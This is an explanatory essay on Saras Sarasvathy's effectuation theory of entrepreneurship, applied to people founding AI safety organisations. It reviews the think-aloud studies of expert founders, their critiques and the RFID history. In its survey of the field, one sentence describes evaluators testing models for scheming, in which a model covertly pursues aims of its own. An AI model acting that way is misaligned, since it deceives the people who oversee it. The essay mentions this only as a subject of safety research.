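# Effectuation and the founding of AI safety organisations

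## What is effectuation, and why might an AI safety founder consider it?

Effectuation is a theory of how people build new ventures when they cannot foresee the results. Saras Sarasvathy, a professor at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, introduced the term in a 2001 paper in the *Academy of Management Review* to describe an approach she found among experienced entrepreneurs. These entrepreneurs put little weight on forecasts. They start from what they already have, risk only what they can bear to lose, and let the people who join them help decide what the venture becomes. The theory began with the study of companies, but it may also matter to founders of AI safety organisations, who have to act before anyone knows when very capable AI will arrive or how hard it will be to make it safe.

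In an interview with Newman (2019), in *Q&A*, Sarasvathy illustrates effectuation by comparing two cooks. One picks a dish, reads the recipe and shops for the ingredients. The other looks in the fridge and works out what to make from what is there. If a neighbour drops by with an unexpected ingredient, the first cook probably has no use for it, while the second may make a different dinner.

The recipe cook follows causal logic, or causation, which means choosing a goal, predicting what will reach it and then gathering the means. The fridge cook follows effectual logic, or effectuation, which means starting with the available means and letting the goal form along the way, relying on forecasts as little as possible. Perry, Chandler and Markova (2012), in *Entrepreneurial Effectuation*, a review of the early research, quote the 2001 definitions. In causation, the decision-maker holds the effect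 fixed and chooses among means of producing it, while in effectuation they hold the means fixed and choose among effects those means could produce. Both cooks want dinner, so effectuation is compatible with having an aim, as long as the aim is loose enough for several dishes to satisfy it.

Business schools have mostly taught students to set a goal, estimate costs and work backwards to a plan. Sarasvathy likes to contrast this with the story of a woman who worked at a Chinese import-export company in the 1980s and wondered what happened to the cartons in which China shipped its goods. Starting with about $5,000 in savings, she travelled to the United States and found that companies would pay her to take the empty cartons away. She then persuaded a shipping line to carry them back to China on ships that were returning empty, and teamed up with small manufacturers to build a recycling plant.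 The story illustrates the logic of effectuation because she never needed to estimate the world market for used cardboard. It cannot test that logic, because it was picked for its happy ending.

Sarasvathy sees a role for causal logic too. According to Perry and colleagues, she argued in 2001 that founders rely on effectual logic early and shift towards causal logic once the firm and its market become more predictable.

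### The five principles

The theory's five principles come from a study in which Sarasvathy listened to 45 expert entrepreneurs think aloud about building an imaginary company. In the version that Sarasvathy, in *Effectuation*, a short book of 2024, sets out, each one replaces a habit of causal planning:

- Bird in hand: founders begin with who they are, what they know and whom they know, instead of with a goal or a predicted opportunity.
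- Affordable loss: they put in no more than they can afford to lose, instead of calculating an expected return.
- Crazy quilt: they work with whoever commits real resources, instead of pursuing a list of target partners.
- Lemonade: they make use of surprises, pleasant or not, instead of trying to avoid them.
- Pilot in the plane: they treat the future as something people make, instead of as a trend to forecast.

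The names came after the ideas, as a teaching aid. A crazy quilt is a patchwork with no set pattern. It stands for a venture shaped by self-selecting partners, who gain a say in what it becomes by committing something real to it. The pilot stands for people steering, rather than following a course that outside forces have already fixed.

What the five have in common is that each lets a founder decide something without a forecast. Whether a founder can afford to lose four months' salary depends on the founder's bank account and circumstances, which the founder can inspect today. Whether the project will repay those four months depends on the future. Sarasvathy's term for shaping outcomes through things one can already do or decide is non-predictive control. (It has nothing to do with "AI control", the field that studies how to keep AI systems in check.)

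The principles describe how founders reason, which is hard to observe from outside. A founder who signs up a partner may be letting that partner help shape the venture, which would be effectual, or may be following a business plan. According to Perry and colleagues, research on effectuation grew slowly in its first decade partly because it is difficult to turn a theory about thinking into observable behaviour.

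### Three urns

Setting forecasts aside makes sense only if they are bad, and they can be bad in different ways. Sarasvathy explains the distinctions with urns, drawing on the economist Frank Knight, who wrote *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921).

The urn for risk holds fifty green balls and fifty red ones. A player can't predict the next colour but knows the odds, and can use them to calculate whether a bet is worth taking. Suppose a bet costs $1 and pays $3 on green. Its expected return is 0.5 × $3 − $1, or 50 cents per bet, so anyone who can play many times should play.

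For plain uncertainty, the urn holds an unknown number of balls in an unknown number of colours. The player can't calculate the odds at first, but can estimate them by repeatedly drawing a ball, noting its colour and putting it back. If half the balls are green, an estimate from 100 draws will typically miss the true share by about five percentage points, and an estimate from 10,000 draws by about half a point. After that the player can calculate odds much as before, though the draws take time and money.

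Knightian uncertainty is like drawing from an urn that holds random objects, not only balls. A player might draw a glove, then a key, then a frog. More draws do not help, because there is no stable set of things whose frequencies the player could estimate. The player cannot calculate an expected return, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, because neither the full list of outcomes nor their probabilities are available. In Sarasvathy's terms, the distribution is unknowable as well as unknown.

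She adds two difficulties that founders face besides the strange urn. One is goal ambiguity, which means that people may have an aspiration without a clear goal. The other is isotropy, which means that nobody can tell in advance which information will turn out to be relevant. Working out which facts to monitor is therefore much of a founder's problem.

Sarasvathy grants that prediction works well for the urn of known colours and can work, with more effort, for the urn that a player has to sample. She also concedes that expert entrepreneurs may distrust forecasts even when forecasts would have helped them. The argument for effectuation is therefore strongest for someone who faces Knightian uncertainty, and people have to judge for themselves whether they face it.

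### The organisations and their founders

AI safety aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing grave harm, whether through misuse or by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The organisations working on it have little else in common. Research groups such as FAR.AI and Timaeus look for ways to understand AI models and make them more reliable. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous abilities and for behaviour such as scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. Safety companies such as Goodfire and Virtue AI try to build businesses around inspecting or securing AI systems.

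Training programmes such as MATS, BlueDot and ARENA bring new people into AI safety. In its guide *AI safety fieldbuilding*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours counts them as "fieldbuilding", the development of talent and infrastructure, and argues that an hour of fieldbuilding done well can enable many hours of direct work.

Policy groups, which advise governments or campaign for rules, can differ greatly from one another. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes*, the personal notes of a contractor who tried in spring 2026 to list every organisation in the field, describes Americans for Responsible Innovation as founded by a former congressman, with 34 employees and probably more than $20 million a year. The notes also describe a Chinese counterpart, CnAISDA, which has no staff and almost no budget. It works as a network of existing institutions and represents them abroad. *Map of AI Safety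 v2*, an online directory run by volunteers, sorts the field into 16 categories, from governance to podcasts, plus a section for discontinued projects.

Some people in the field want many more founders. *AI Safety Undervalues Founders* (Kidd, 2025) argues that AI safety gives too much status to researchers and too little to people who build organisations. Kidd helps run MATS. By his figures, applications for its research fellowships grow 1.8-fold a year, while the supply of working research talent grows only 1.25-fold. He would like the field to be 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. At 1.25-fold a year, it would grow only about sixfold in that time; tenfold growth would require 1.33-fold a year, and hundredfold growth about 1.78-fold. Kidd declares his conflict of interest as a founder and calls much of the post "hot takes", and several readers disputed it sharply. Still, incubators now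 help people start AI safety organisations, and those people need a way to decide what to start.

### What a founder has to decide

Which project a founder should choose depends partly on AI timelines and alignment difficulty, both of which are uncertain. AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability, and informed people's estimates differ by decades. Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make advanced AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. A programme that takes students through a five-year doctorate contributes little if the decisive systems arrive in three years. If alignment turns out to be fairly easy, the useful work may be getting developers to adopt existing methods. If it is very hard, the founder might do more good with basic research, or by helping governments to slow AI development.

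The field's usual tool for such choices is a theory of change, a stated chain of causes from an organisation's activities to the result it wants. For a training programme, the chain might be that the programme teaches researchers, the researchers find jobs, their work yields better safety methods, developers adopt the methods, and the resulting systems are less dangerous. This is causal logic, because it starts from the goal and works back, and every link is a prediction. If each of the five links were 80% likely to hold, given the ones before it, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and a founder seldom has grounds for a figure as definite as 80%. Kidd advises would-be founders to draft a one-page pitch or theory of change and share it with friends, on forums and at office happy hours. Drafting the page is causal, but sharing it could be causal or effectual,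 depending on whether the founder wants comments on a plan or people who will commit to something and change the plan.

The founder must choose a legal form as well as a project. An analysis in Lawfare explains that a nonprofit corporation may not distribute profits to private individuals and must put any surplus back into its mission. An ordinary company faces legal and cultural pressure to favour its shareholders' returns, although the law gives managers considerable room to weigh social risks. A public benefit corporation falls between the two, as a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

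Founders do not always choose a permanent legal structure at the start, or try to. Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it would leave its fiscal sponsor, the established nonprofit through which it had legally operated, and become a public benefit corporation. It had said publicly since 2023 that it might. Luthien, a much smaller group, announced a similar move after joining a short programme for start-ups, known as an accelerator, that accepted only for-profits. It also complained that grants moved more slowly than the market it hoped to influence, and it was still waiting for the tax authorities to rule on its charitable status.

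A founder also has to decide how much money, and how many years of several people's careers, to commit to a project before anyone knows how much time is left or which technical problem will matter.

Effectuation offers a way to begin without settling those questions. Imagine an engineer who has spent four years studying the inner workings of AI models, has eight months of savings and knows two people at a government testing institute. An engineer following causal logic would estimate when dangerous systems will appear, decide which problem will be most pressing by then, and raise money for a programme to solve it. If the estimate is wrong by three years, the plan could fail. An effectual engineer might instead spend three months building a rough tool for the two contacts to try, and ask what they would commit in return, such as staff time, data or perhaps a contract. The engineer loses three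 months if they commit nothing, but any commitment gives the project new means and a narrower direction.

The effectual engineer who works on AI safety still relies on a forecast that advanced AI may be dangerous and that somebody can do something about it. This founder also has less freedom to change goals than the fridge cook, who can switch from soup to an omelette and still have dinner. An AI safety founder who drifts into a profitable business with no bearing on safety has lost the reason for starting.

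Nobody appears to have published a study that applies effectuation by name to founders of AI safety organisations, so applying it to them means extending, by inference, a theory about mostly commercial ventures. The literature on effectuation is large, although Darden's *Effectuation* page gives two different counts of peer-reviewed articles, "more than 700" in one place and "over 2,000" in another. According to Sarasvathy, researchers have studied effectuation in family firms, international business, corporate research departments, social media and social enterprise. Of these, only social enterprise, where founders pursue a social purpose through trade, comes close to AI safety. She also acknowledges that existing studies have largely aimed to show that people use effectuation, which is a more modest goal than showing when it helps.

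The main weakness in the analogy is feedback. A commercial founder who makes a wrong choice finds out when customers stop paying. A reader who replied to Kidd's post observed that AI safety founders must keep making hard judgements about what is best and often get no clear signal from reality when they are wrong. Another argued that for nonprofits the signals come mainly from funders, AI companies and local prestige. Effectuation relies heavily on other people's commitments to guide a venture. In commerce, a customer's commitment is already part of what the founder wants, but in AI safety other people's commitments may not be. Brinkman and plex (2026) warn in *Two Skillsets You Need to Launch an Impactful AI Safety (or EA) Project* that a project can attract users, citations and participants without reducing the risk at all, and that its founders may never notice.

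## What did the studies of expert entrepreneurs find?

Sarasvathy built the theory of effectuation on recordings of successful founders solving business problems aloud. She made them in the late 1990s as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. Her supervisor was Herbert Simon, whose work on chess masters had set off decades of research comparing experts with beginners in fields from medicine to firefighting. Sarasvathy wanted to know whether people who repeatedly start companies also share a way of thinking, and whether anyone could teach it.

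By her own account, Sarasvathy defined an expert entrepreneur as someone who had spent at least ten years starting and running several ventures full-time, with failures as well as successes, and had taken at least one company public. She wrote to all 245 people who met the criteria, and 45 of them, about 18%, agreed to take part. In an interview with the University of Virginia, she called the 245 the only people in the world who fit her definition at the time, but she found them through two American lists. According to *Effectual versus predictive logics in entrepreneurial decision-making* (Dew, Read and colleagues, 2009), which Sarasvathy co-wrote, these were a venture capitalist's list of the hundred most successful entrepreneurs from 1960 to 1985 and the national winners of Ernst & Young's Entrepreneur of the Year awards.

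Accounts differ on how much experience she required. The journalist Leigh Buchanan reported a minimum of 15 years in *How Great Entrepreneurs Think...And Succeed* (RealClearMarkets, 2011). Dew and colleagues also mention "over 15 years" in their summary, but their formal criterion is more than ten years with one company. Ten is more plausible, because the least experienced founder they analysed had worked for only 12 years in his own ventures.

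Most of the published results come from 27 of the 45 recordings. Sarasvathy kept the other 18 for later studies, according to the RealClearMarkets article. She and her colleagues have reanalysed the recordings of the same 27 founders several times, most recently in 2018, so the papers that agree about how experts think are largely based on one small sample.

### An imaginary company

The founders had made their money in industries including software, biotechnology, retail, railroads and steel. A problem about any one of these industries would have favoured some founders, so Sarasvathy chose a product about entrepreneurship. She asked each founder to imagine that they owned Venturing, a computer game in which players start and run a simulated company, and had a little money to build a business around it.

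The problem set was 17 pages long and contained ten decisions. It opened with questions about who might buy the game, who might compete with it, what the founder would want to know about them and how the founder would find out. It then provided market research, including the sizes of three groups of possible buyers (young adults, older adults and educators), two surveys of what people would pay, a focus group of teachers and the cost of selling through different channels. The founder now had to choose which group to sell to, at what price and how. Later decisions dealt with funding, hiring, growth, crises and leaving the company. Sarasvathy says the sessions lasted between two and four hours.

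The founders had to say everything they were thinking while they worked on the problem. Psychologists call this a think-aloud protocol. They prefer it to interviewing people afterwards because people tend to invent a good story when recalling a decision, and speaking as they work leaves them less time to do so. Sarasvathy stayed silent unless a founder stopped talking for more than four seconds, when she prompted him to continue.

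By about the third recording, Sarasvathy had noticed that the founders disliked market research. One of them began listing the information he would need about students and trainees, then interrupted himself to say "I'd just go sell it", explaining that he would try to make sales even before starting production. She came to think that the founders distrusted predictions of every kind. She looked for theories of prediction, found Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, and used it to sort what the founders had said. Because her theory came out of these recordings, they can't also serve as an independent test of it.

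An early paper on the 27 protocols, listed in the *Effectuation Publications Library*, found that about 63% of the founders reasoned effectually more than three-quarters of the time. *Effectual entrepreneurial expertise* (Sarasvathy, Dew and colleagues, 2007) then compared the founders with 37 MBA students. It found that 89% of the founders (24 of 27) used effectuation more than causation, while 81% of the students (30 of 37) used causation more.

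### Founders and business students

Dew and colleagues published the fullest comparison of these two groups in 2009. They analysed only the first two problems, on finding and choosing a market. One researcher read four transcripts picked at random, two from each group, and listed features to code numerically, such as each mention of a partnership or whether the speaker believed the market figures. The researcher extended the list while reading the rest, and two colleagues tried it out. An outside coder who did not know the hypotheses then coded every transcript. Agreement between the codings averaged 0.82, where 1 would be perfect, and never fell below 0.67.

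| What the speakers did | 27 expert founders | 37 MBA students |
|---|---|---|
| Raised costs or the money available | 24 people, 108 mentions | 16 people, 27 mentions |
| Talked about building the venture as a whole | 21 people, 123 mentions | 4 people, 5 mentions |
| Mentioned partnerships | 55% of people, 21 partnerships | 10% of people, 5 partnerships |
| Distinct markets the group named | 28 | 12 |
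| Suggested buyers outside the three groups supplied | 12 people | 2 people |
| Accepted the market research | 13 people | 34 people |
| Mentions of gut feeling, intuition or the like | 9 | 6 |

In their text, Dew and colleagues report that 15 expert founders and 2 students rejected the market research, but their table gives 14 and 3. On either count, close to half of the experts accepted the research. This is milder than Sarasvathy's account to Buchanan, in which experts handed data about the future "just dismiss it".

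The founders appealed to gut feeling about as often as the students did, with a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This rules out the easy explanation that the founders rejected forecasts and relied on instinct instead. They talked about what things would cost, whom they could bring in and how quickly they could reach a customer.

It is more doubtful that these counts capture the principles of effectuation well. For instance, the researchers measured affordable loss mainly by counting references to costs and available money, but someone calculating an expected return also has to consider costs. They also took a preference for selling to several groups at once as a sign of seeking the largest return, and students showed this preference more. It could equally be a sign that the students hadn't learned how hard it is to sell to one group.

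Dew and colleagues measured whether people started from their means by counting how often they drew on personal experience. The founders drew on it far more often than the students, but they had started seven ventures each on average, and 87% of the students had never started one. Dew and colleagues had too little material to test whether the founders also reasoned from whom they knew or who they were.

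Partnerships are a somewhat better measure, since students with no contacts could still have imagined looking for partners. The result on selling was similar, though the numbers were small. Of the six founders and eight students who chose to sell directly to customers, three founders said they would do the selling themselves, while all eight students would have hired a sales force. Still, nobody could commit anything to an imaginary company, so the exercise could not show a real partner changing a founder's goal.

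Dew and colleagues did not examine the lemonade principle, which is to make use of surprises. To keep the sessions short, they analysed a task in which nothing unexpected happened. This gap is important for anyone thinking of founding an AI safety organisation, because effectuation appeals to people in that field partly as a way to cope when a new model or law upsets the plan.

The founders also talked more than the students, and individual transcripts ranged from 135 to 2,691 words. People who talk more tend to mention more of everything, so this probably inflates the founders' raw counts. It can hardly account for the whole difference, because the founders brought up money about four times each and the students less than once, while mentions of gut feeling did not rise in the same way.

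Dew and colleagues then gave each person a "framing score", with a point for every answer typical of the experts. They graphed the scores, which separate the two groups cleanly, and called the contrast stark and striking. But they built the score only from items on which the groups had already differed significantly, so a gap was certain to appear. The counts for individual items are therefore better evidence than the graph.

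### Founders and executives

*Microfoundations for New Market Creation* (Dew, Read and colleagues, 2018) compared the original 27 founders with 34 executives from multinational firms, who worked on the same two problems. This was a stricter comparison than one with students, because almost any experienced businessperson would differ from students. The executives had spent an average of 14.8 years in large organisations, and most (85%) had never been part of a start-up.

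The executives tended to look for a big market and then plan how to capture it. They based decisions on the size or scope of the market an average of 1.85 times each, compared with 0.41 times for the founders. When choosing how to distribute the game, 26 of 33 executives (one is missing from this count) worked back from the group of buyers they had already picked. Of the 27 founders, 7 did so. Partnerships came up in 15 of the founders' transcripts and 8 of the executives'.

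The founders thought of 28 new markets in total, and the comparison group thought of 19. The averages per person were 2.37 and 1.59. Dew and colleagues call this difference significant, but its p-value is 0.054, and the conventional threshold is below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the groups did not really differ. This comparison is the weakest of the six, and it concerns the claim in the paper's title.

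Across the two papers, the executives named more new markets than the students (19 against 12, from a slightly smaller group), and a larger share of them mentioned partnerships (24% against about 10%). Most of both groups had no founding experience, so some of the original gap between experts and students may come from age or general business experience. The comparison is rough because the researchers coded the two studies separately.

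In the 2018 figures, the founders also look less purely effectual than in the textbook version of the theory. Only 13 of the 27 mentioned what they personally had, what they knew or whom they knew when reasoning about how to approach the market. The founders went beyond the information they were given more often than the executives did, but most also used it, with 22 of the 27 choosing at least one of the groups of buyers in the problem set.

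Dew and colleagues argue that executives have learned to coordinate large pools of resources in pursuit of growth big enough to matter to a big company, while founders have learned to work with little money and a lot of uncertainty. They do not conclude that the founders' way is better. A new AI safety group is usually closer to the founders' situation, at least in how little money it has. But participants in this exercise could invent new markets for a computer game without spending anything. Within a few minutes, one founder moved from teaching entrepreneurship to helping people win promotion at large companies, and then to training negotiators.

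### Does experience explain the difference?

The journal that published the 2009 paper printed a critique directly after it, Baron (2009), *Effectual versus predictive logics in entrepreneurial decision making*. Its title repeats the paper's and adds that "Caution" is essential for now. Baron accepted that the two groups differed and asked why. Dew and colleagues had implied that years of starting companies taught the founders to think effectually. Baron called this reasonable but said the study's design could not establish it.

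His main objection is that the researchers used a post-test-only design with nonequivalent groups. They tested everyone once, after the experience that was supposed to have changed them, and the groups differed in many ways besides that experience. Without recordings of the founders from before their first ventures, nobody can tell whether they learned to think effectually or had always done so. People who already dislike planning may be more likely to start companies and keep starting them.

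Age is the most obvious other difference. The founders were born in 1943 on average, and the students in 1970. A man who began his career in the 1960s might distrust market surveys because of his age or generation, whatever his occupation. The age gap is smaller in the comparison with executives, who averaged 41 to the founders' 55.

Baron also found the paper's links to research on expert performance unclear, though he thought the paper was a creative contribution. Dew and colleagues seem never to have published a reply. In the issue's listing on RePEc, an index of economics research, a paper on another subject follows Baron's commentary.

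Dew and colleagues had, however, already conceded much of his case in the 2009 paper. They say that they cannot rule out age as an explanation, and that they only assume, without testing it, that the founders acquired their logic through experience. They write that a strong claim would need a series of studies of entrepreneurs with different amounts of experience. They defend using students partly on practical grounds, because a random sample of beginners would include people who had never heard of a market segment, and confusion over vocabulary would make the results harder to interpret.

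They also suggest that inexperience alone could not explain how uniform the students were, and that their business degree may have taught them to reason causally. Buchanan's article lends this some support. It reports that Sarasvathy's early work on first-time founders found them spread across the scale from effectual to causal, with MBA holders leaning causal and those who had grown up around family businesses leaning effectual. If that holds up, the contrast between experts and students is partly an effect of business education.

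None of these studies tested the effects of teaching effectuation, so they don't show whether someone starting a first AI safety organisation would benefit from adopting the experts' habits.

*Effectual Versus Predictive Logics in Entrepreneurial Decision-Making* (Hatt, 2018), an undergraduate honours thesis at the University of Maine, repeated the 2009 study with five experts and five novices from Maine. Most of the results were similar, but some measures differed. Hatt recruited the participants through personal contacts and attributed many of the differences to the small sample and the changed conditions. It is mildly encouraging that someone outside the original team found a similar pattern, but ten participants are too few to settle much, and repeating the same design doesn't address Baron's objection.

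### A sample of winners

The founders in the original study had companies with annual revenues of $200 million to $6.5 billion, and all of them came from a pool that Sarasvathy had compiled from lists of the most successful founders. The study is therefore open to the charge of survivorship bias, the mistake of studying only people who succeeded and attributing their success to whatever they have in common.

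Studying only successful founders can be misleading. Suppose that 1,000 people start companies, 900 of them reasoning effectually and 100 causally, and that each has a 3% chance of building a large public company regardless of how they reason. On average, 27 effectual founders and 3 causal ones will succeed. A researcher who interviews only the winners will find that 90% of them are effectual, almost exactly the share in the 2007 paper, even though effectuation helped nobody. To find out whether effectuation works, the researcher would also have to know how common it was among founders who failed. Neither comparison group provides that information, because hardly any of the students or executives had founded anything.

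Dew and colleagues answer part of this charge by arguing that their two lists drew on virtually every enduring company that an entrepreneur created in the United States between 1960 and 1996, so the sample represents expert entrepreneurs fairly. It may well do so, but including only enduring companies introduces the bias. Sarasvathy also required her experts to have experienced failure, so they had the chance to learn from it. But all of them also had at least one very large success, which most founders never have.

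Dew and colleagues define expertise as reliably superior performance, but their founders had started about seven ventures each and needed to take only one public. Although impressive, that record is much weaker evidence of reliable skill than a chess master's hundreds of games against rated opponents. The usual defence of studying only experts, that nobody complains when chess researchers leave out bad players, is therefore weaker for these founders. Dew and colleagues nevertheless suggest that their findings count against the view, common among economists, that entrepreneurial success is mostly luck. Lucky people can also share a way of thinking, and telling whether this one helps would require data on how ventures turned out.

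What the founders said may also differ from what they would do. Thinking aloud protects against faulty memory, but they were discussing a company that did not exist, with no money at stake and an admiring researcher in the room. Many successful founders enjoy describing themselves as people who ignore the experts and act. Some evidence suggests that they do behave this way at the start. Buchanan's article, first published in the business magazine *Inc.*, cites the magazine's survey of chief executives on its list of leading private companies, in which 60% had not written a business plan before launching and only 12% had done market research. This survey, too, covered only successful companies. Planning also seems to return as companies grow. One founder in Sarasvathy's recordings said he had ordered his staff not to think about competitors, but mentioned that he gave every employee a copy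 of the annual plan.

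## How does a founder act on it, step by step?

The recordings of expert founders end before anyone else joins the venture. Effectuation's account of what happens next relies on a second study, by Sarasvathy's colleague Nicholas Dew, of the history of radio-frequency identification (RFID), the technology in toll passes and electronic key cards. In *New market creation through transformation* (2005), Sarasvathy and Dew used both studies to model how a founder's first conversations can grow into a new market. Sarasvathy gives a later version of the model in her 2024 book.

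### The effectual cycle

The model is a loop. Suppose two engineers want to start an AI safety organisation and can afford to lose $40,000 and six months. They might go round the loop like this:

1. They list their means. Both have built tests for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, and one of them used to work with the head of security at a small AI company.
2. They imagine what they could do with those means. They could audit one company's agent, publish a free testing tool, teach a course or start a three-year research programme.
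3. They drop anything whose loss they could not afford. The research programme goes, because if it failed they would have lost three years.
4. They talk to people, starting with those they know and anyone they happen to meet.
5. They take on whoever commits. The head of security offers access to the company's agent and a colleague's help one day a week, provided the audit looks at how the agent handles passwords. A professor calls the idea exciting and offers nothing. The head of security is now a partner and the professor isn't.
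6. They revise their means and goals. They have gained a system to test and an extra pair of hands, and their broad interest in testing has become an audit with passwords in it.
7. They go round again with the new means, or stop.

Sarasvathy thinks a founder can complete the first three steps in a day. She expects the resulting ideas to be ordinary, and any novelty to come later, as partners reshape them. The loop can also start elsewhere, for instance with a chance conversation. If something outside the venture's control happens, such as a new law or the loss of a key partner, the founders try to treat it as one more resource or constraint and carry on.

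The venture ends if an outside event destroys it, and anyone may leave on reaching the limit of what they can afford to lose. Sarasvathy claims that failure will probably be cheap, since nobody has put in more than that. This holds only if the limit applies to all attempts combined. Engineers with a $40,000 limit who lose $30,000 on a first attempt have $10,000 left for the second. If they allow themselves a fresh $40,000 each time, repeated failures can ruin them even though each loss is within the limit.

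### What a commitment changes

The other steps depend on the fifth, which Sarasvathy and Dew examine through an imaginary sale. An entrepreneur wants to sell a customer 1,000 green widgets at $100 each. The customer says he would buy them if they were blue, but changing the colour would cost $10,000.

She could look for someone who wants green widgets. She could also pay for the change herself, either because she expects the sale or because she can afford to lose $10,000 and might find another use for blue widgets. Sarasvathy and Dew prefer that she ask the customer to put up the $10,000 and offer him the widgets at $80 each. He would pay $90,000 in all, which is less than the original price. He might ask for a share in the product instead of the discount, which would make him a partner.

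The offer costs the entrepreneur $10,000 if the customer would have bought anyway. Paying for the change herself would leave her with $90,000 of his $100,000, before the cost of making the widgets, while her offer leaves her with $80,000. If he would have walked away, the offer saves her the $10,000 she would have spent on the change. Provided he is as likely to accept the offer as he would have been to buy later, paying for the change herself has the higher expected value whenever that likelihood is above 50%. The advantage of the offer is that she gets an answer today, before she has spent anything.

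She will also lose some real customers who would have bought blue widgets but won't pay in advance. Sarasvathy and Dew would rather lose a possible customer than let someone who will never buy dictate the design. The two engineers would likewise lose some companies that might have used a finished audit but won't lend staff to an unfinished one.

Once the customer has paid, the venture has $10,000, a buyer and whatever the buyer knows, but it can no longer easily sell green widgets. Each later partner also adds resources and removes some of the remaining choices. Sarasvathy and Dew describe this as two simultaneous cycles, one expanding the venture's resources and the other narrowing its goals. A cook whose friend owns a grocery might end up making dishes for its deli counter, while a cook with a friend in the media might make cooking videos. Irreversible spending, such as research on a particular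 design, fixes parts of the venture for everyone who joins later.

Founders who work this way accept a willing partner without first searching for the best one. Sarasvathy and Dew defend this by arguing that nobody can estimate the value of a partner who may not exist. But they add that if founders are reasonably certain a better partner exists, it makes no sense to ignore that partner.

Their real example is Netscape, which made an early commercial web browser. Its founders were Jim Clark, who had already built the computer maker Silicon Graphics, and Marc Andreessen, a young programmer who had written an earlier browser called Mosaic. They decided to work together before they knew what to make. By one account that Sarasvathy and Dew reprint, Clark told Andreessen, "You think of something to do, and I'll fund it." They considered interactive television and an online gaming network for Nintendo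 machines, then settled on rebuilding Mosaic when Andreessen worried that other companies would hire his old teammates.

Repeated refusals are useful too, because they may mean that the product still has to change or that people already have something they like better. Eventually so much about the product is settled that newcomers must accept it more or less as it is. The founders then need to plan and compete like any other firm. Sarasvathy and Dew leave the question of how that switch happens to later research. They call their model an existence proof, meaning that it shows one way a new market could arise. It doesn't show how often markets arise this way.

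### How radio tags reached the shops

Sarasvathy and Dew do not retell the RFID history behind their model, but Sanjay Sarma, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who took part in it, has published two accounts. He doesn't use the vocabulary of effectuation, so matching his story to the cycle requires interpretation.

An RFID tag is a chip with an antenna that answers a radio signal by sending back a number. Sarma (2005), in *A History of the EPC*, recalls rejecting the technology as a graduate student because he thought it too imprecise and expensive. In early 1998 his colleague David Brock brought him an idea from robotics. Robots struggled to recognise objects by sight, so Brock suggested putting a tag on each object and storing the information about it on a network. Sarma still worried about the price, more than a dollar a tag, but he invited Brock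 to join his group.

They started with what was around them. A colleague, Sunny Siu, knew about networks. One student suggested adapting the system that matched internet names to addresses, and another built the first version. The group then fitted a tag reader into an old microwave oven and put tags on a few ready meals, so that the oven could look up the instructions and cook the food by itself. When the head of MIT's mechanical engineering department saw this, he gave them $100,000.

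In early 1999 Sarma and Brock met Kevin Ashton, who managed the Oil of Olay brand for Procter & Gamble in London. Fast-selling products were out of stock about 10% of the time in a typical shop, so Ashton wanted a tag on every item and a reader on every shelf. He had spent a year trying to interest RFID companies, but they gave him reasons why it wouldn't work. Sarma had expected the first use to be in factories, but after meeting Ashton, he and Brock turned to retail.

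Ashton also brought contacts. According to RFID Journal's *RFID Special Achievement Award*, he had met Alan Haberman at a standards conference in Antwerp and introduced him to the MIT researchers. Haberman had helped establish the barcode in the 1970s and was looking for its successor on behalf of the Uniform Code Council, which ran the American barcode system. Sarma writes that the group agreed over a one-hour lunch to turn the robotics project into a new centre with the council's money. Companies that wanted to use tags, rather than those that sold them, would steer it. The Auto-ID Center opened on 30 September 1999, backed by the council, Procter & Gamble and Gillette. Procter & Gamble also paid Ashton's salary while he ran it.

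Sarma (2012), in *How Inexpensive RFID Is Revolutionizing the Supply Chain*, says that the group pitched to more than 30 companies in the months before the launch, and many refused. Large chipmakers' later reactions ranged from disbelief to hostility. A start-up called Alien Technology agreed to make the chips, and its engineers helped write the protocol, the rules by which tags and readers communicate. Another start-up, Matrics, already had its own protocol and offered to open it to everyone if the centre would adopt it as a standard. Sarma had wanted one protocol for the whole world, but he accepted a second because it would unite the field and a single reader could handle both.

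The centre eventually had more than a hundred sponsors. RFID Journal's *The Sound and The Fury* reports that joining cost $300,000 and that a founder of two RFID companies was fed up with the centre. Sarma expected manufacturers to produce about 2.5 billion of the tags in 2012.

Much of this fits the cycle. The group began with its own skills and an old oven, and people who committed something to the project changed it. Ashton changed its market, Haberman its governance and Matrics its technical standard. Each change also ruled out some options. For example, once retailers and their suppliers were paying, the centre could hardly go back to robots.

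Other parts fit badly. Sarma and Brock wanted cheap tags on everything from the start, and no partner changed that goal. Sarma also forecast, from a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that a tag could cost ten cents. He then bet that if the centre made tags simple enough, companies would adopt them and the price would fall. He calls the vision "all or nothing" and the strategy "a big bet". He writes that by early 2000 failure would have meant going bust, with his own career at stake. In 1998 a salaried professor playing with a microwave could afford to lose what he put in. It is much less clear that he could two years later, and the account comes from one of the people who succeeded.

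### Four strategies

Sarma's mixture of improvising and betting is easier to describe using a distinction from Sarasvathy. She treats prediction and control as two separate dimensions, although people usually assume that better prediction brings better control. In her example, a forecast of rain helps a person stay dry, but someone who always carries an umbrella doesn't need the forecast. A founder can likewise rely on prediction, control, both or neither. The table illustrates these four strategies with invented examples from AI safety.

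| | Founder expects little control over events | Founder expects a lot of control over events |
|---|---|---|
| Founder trusts predictions | **Causal:** forecast which safety tests governments will require in three years, and build them | **Visionary:** decide that every large data centre will one day carry a monitoring device, and set out to make it happen |
| Founder distrusts predictions | **Adaptive:** keep plans short and change the research topic whenever a new model comes out | **Effectual:** build a test with the two companies willing to lend staff, and let them help decide what it covers |

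Adaptive and effectual founders are easy to confuse because neither relies on forecasts. Sarasvathy puts Silicon Valley's "agile" and "lean" methods in the adaptive group, since their users try to react quickly to events. An effectual founder tries to get commitments from people, so that there is less to react to. In these terms, Sarma looks mostly effectual in 1998 and closer to visionary by 2000.

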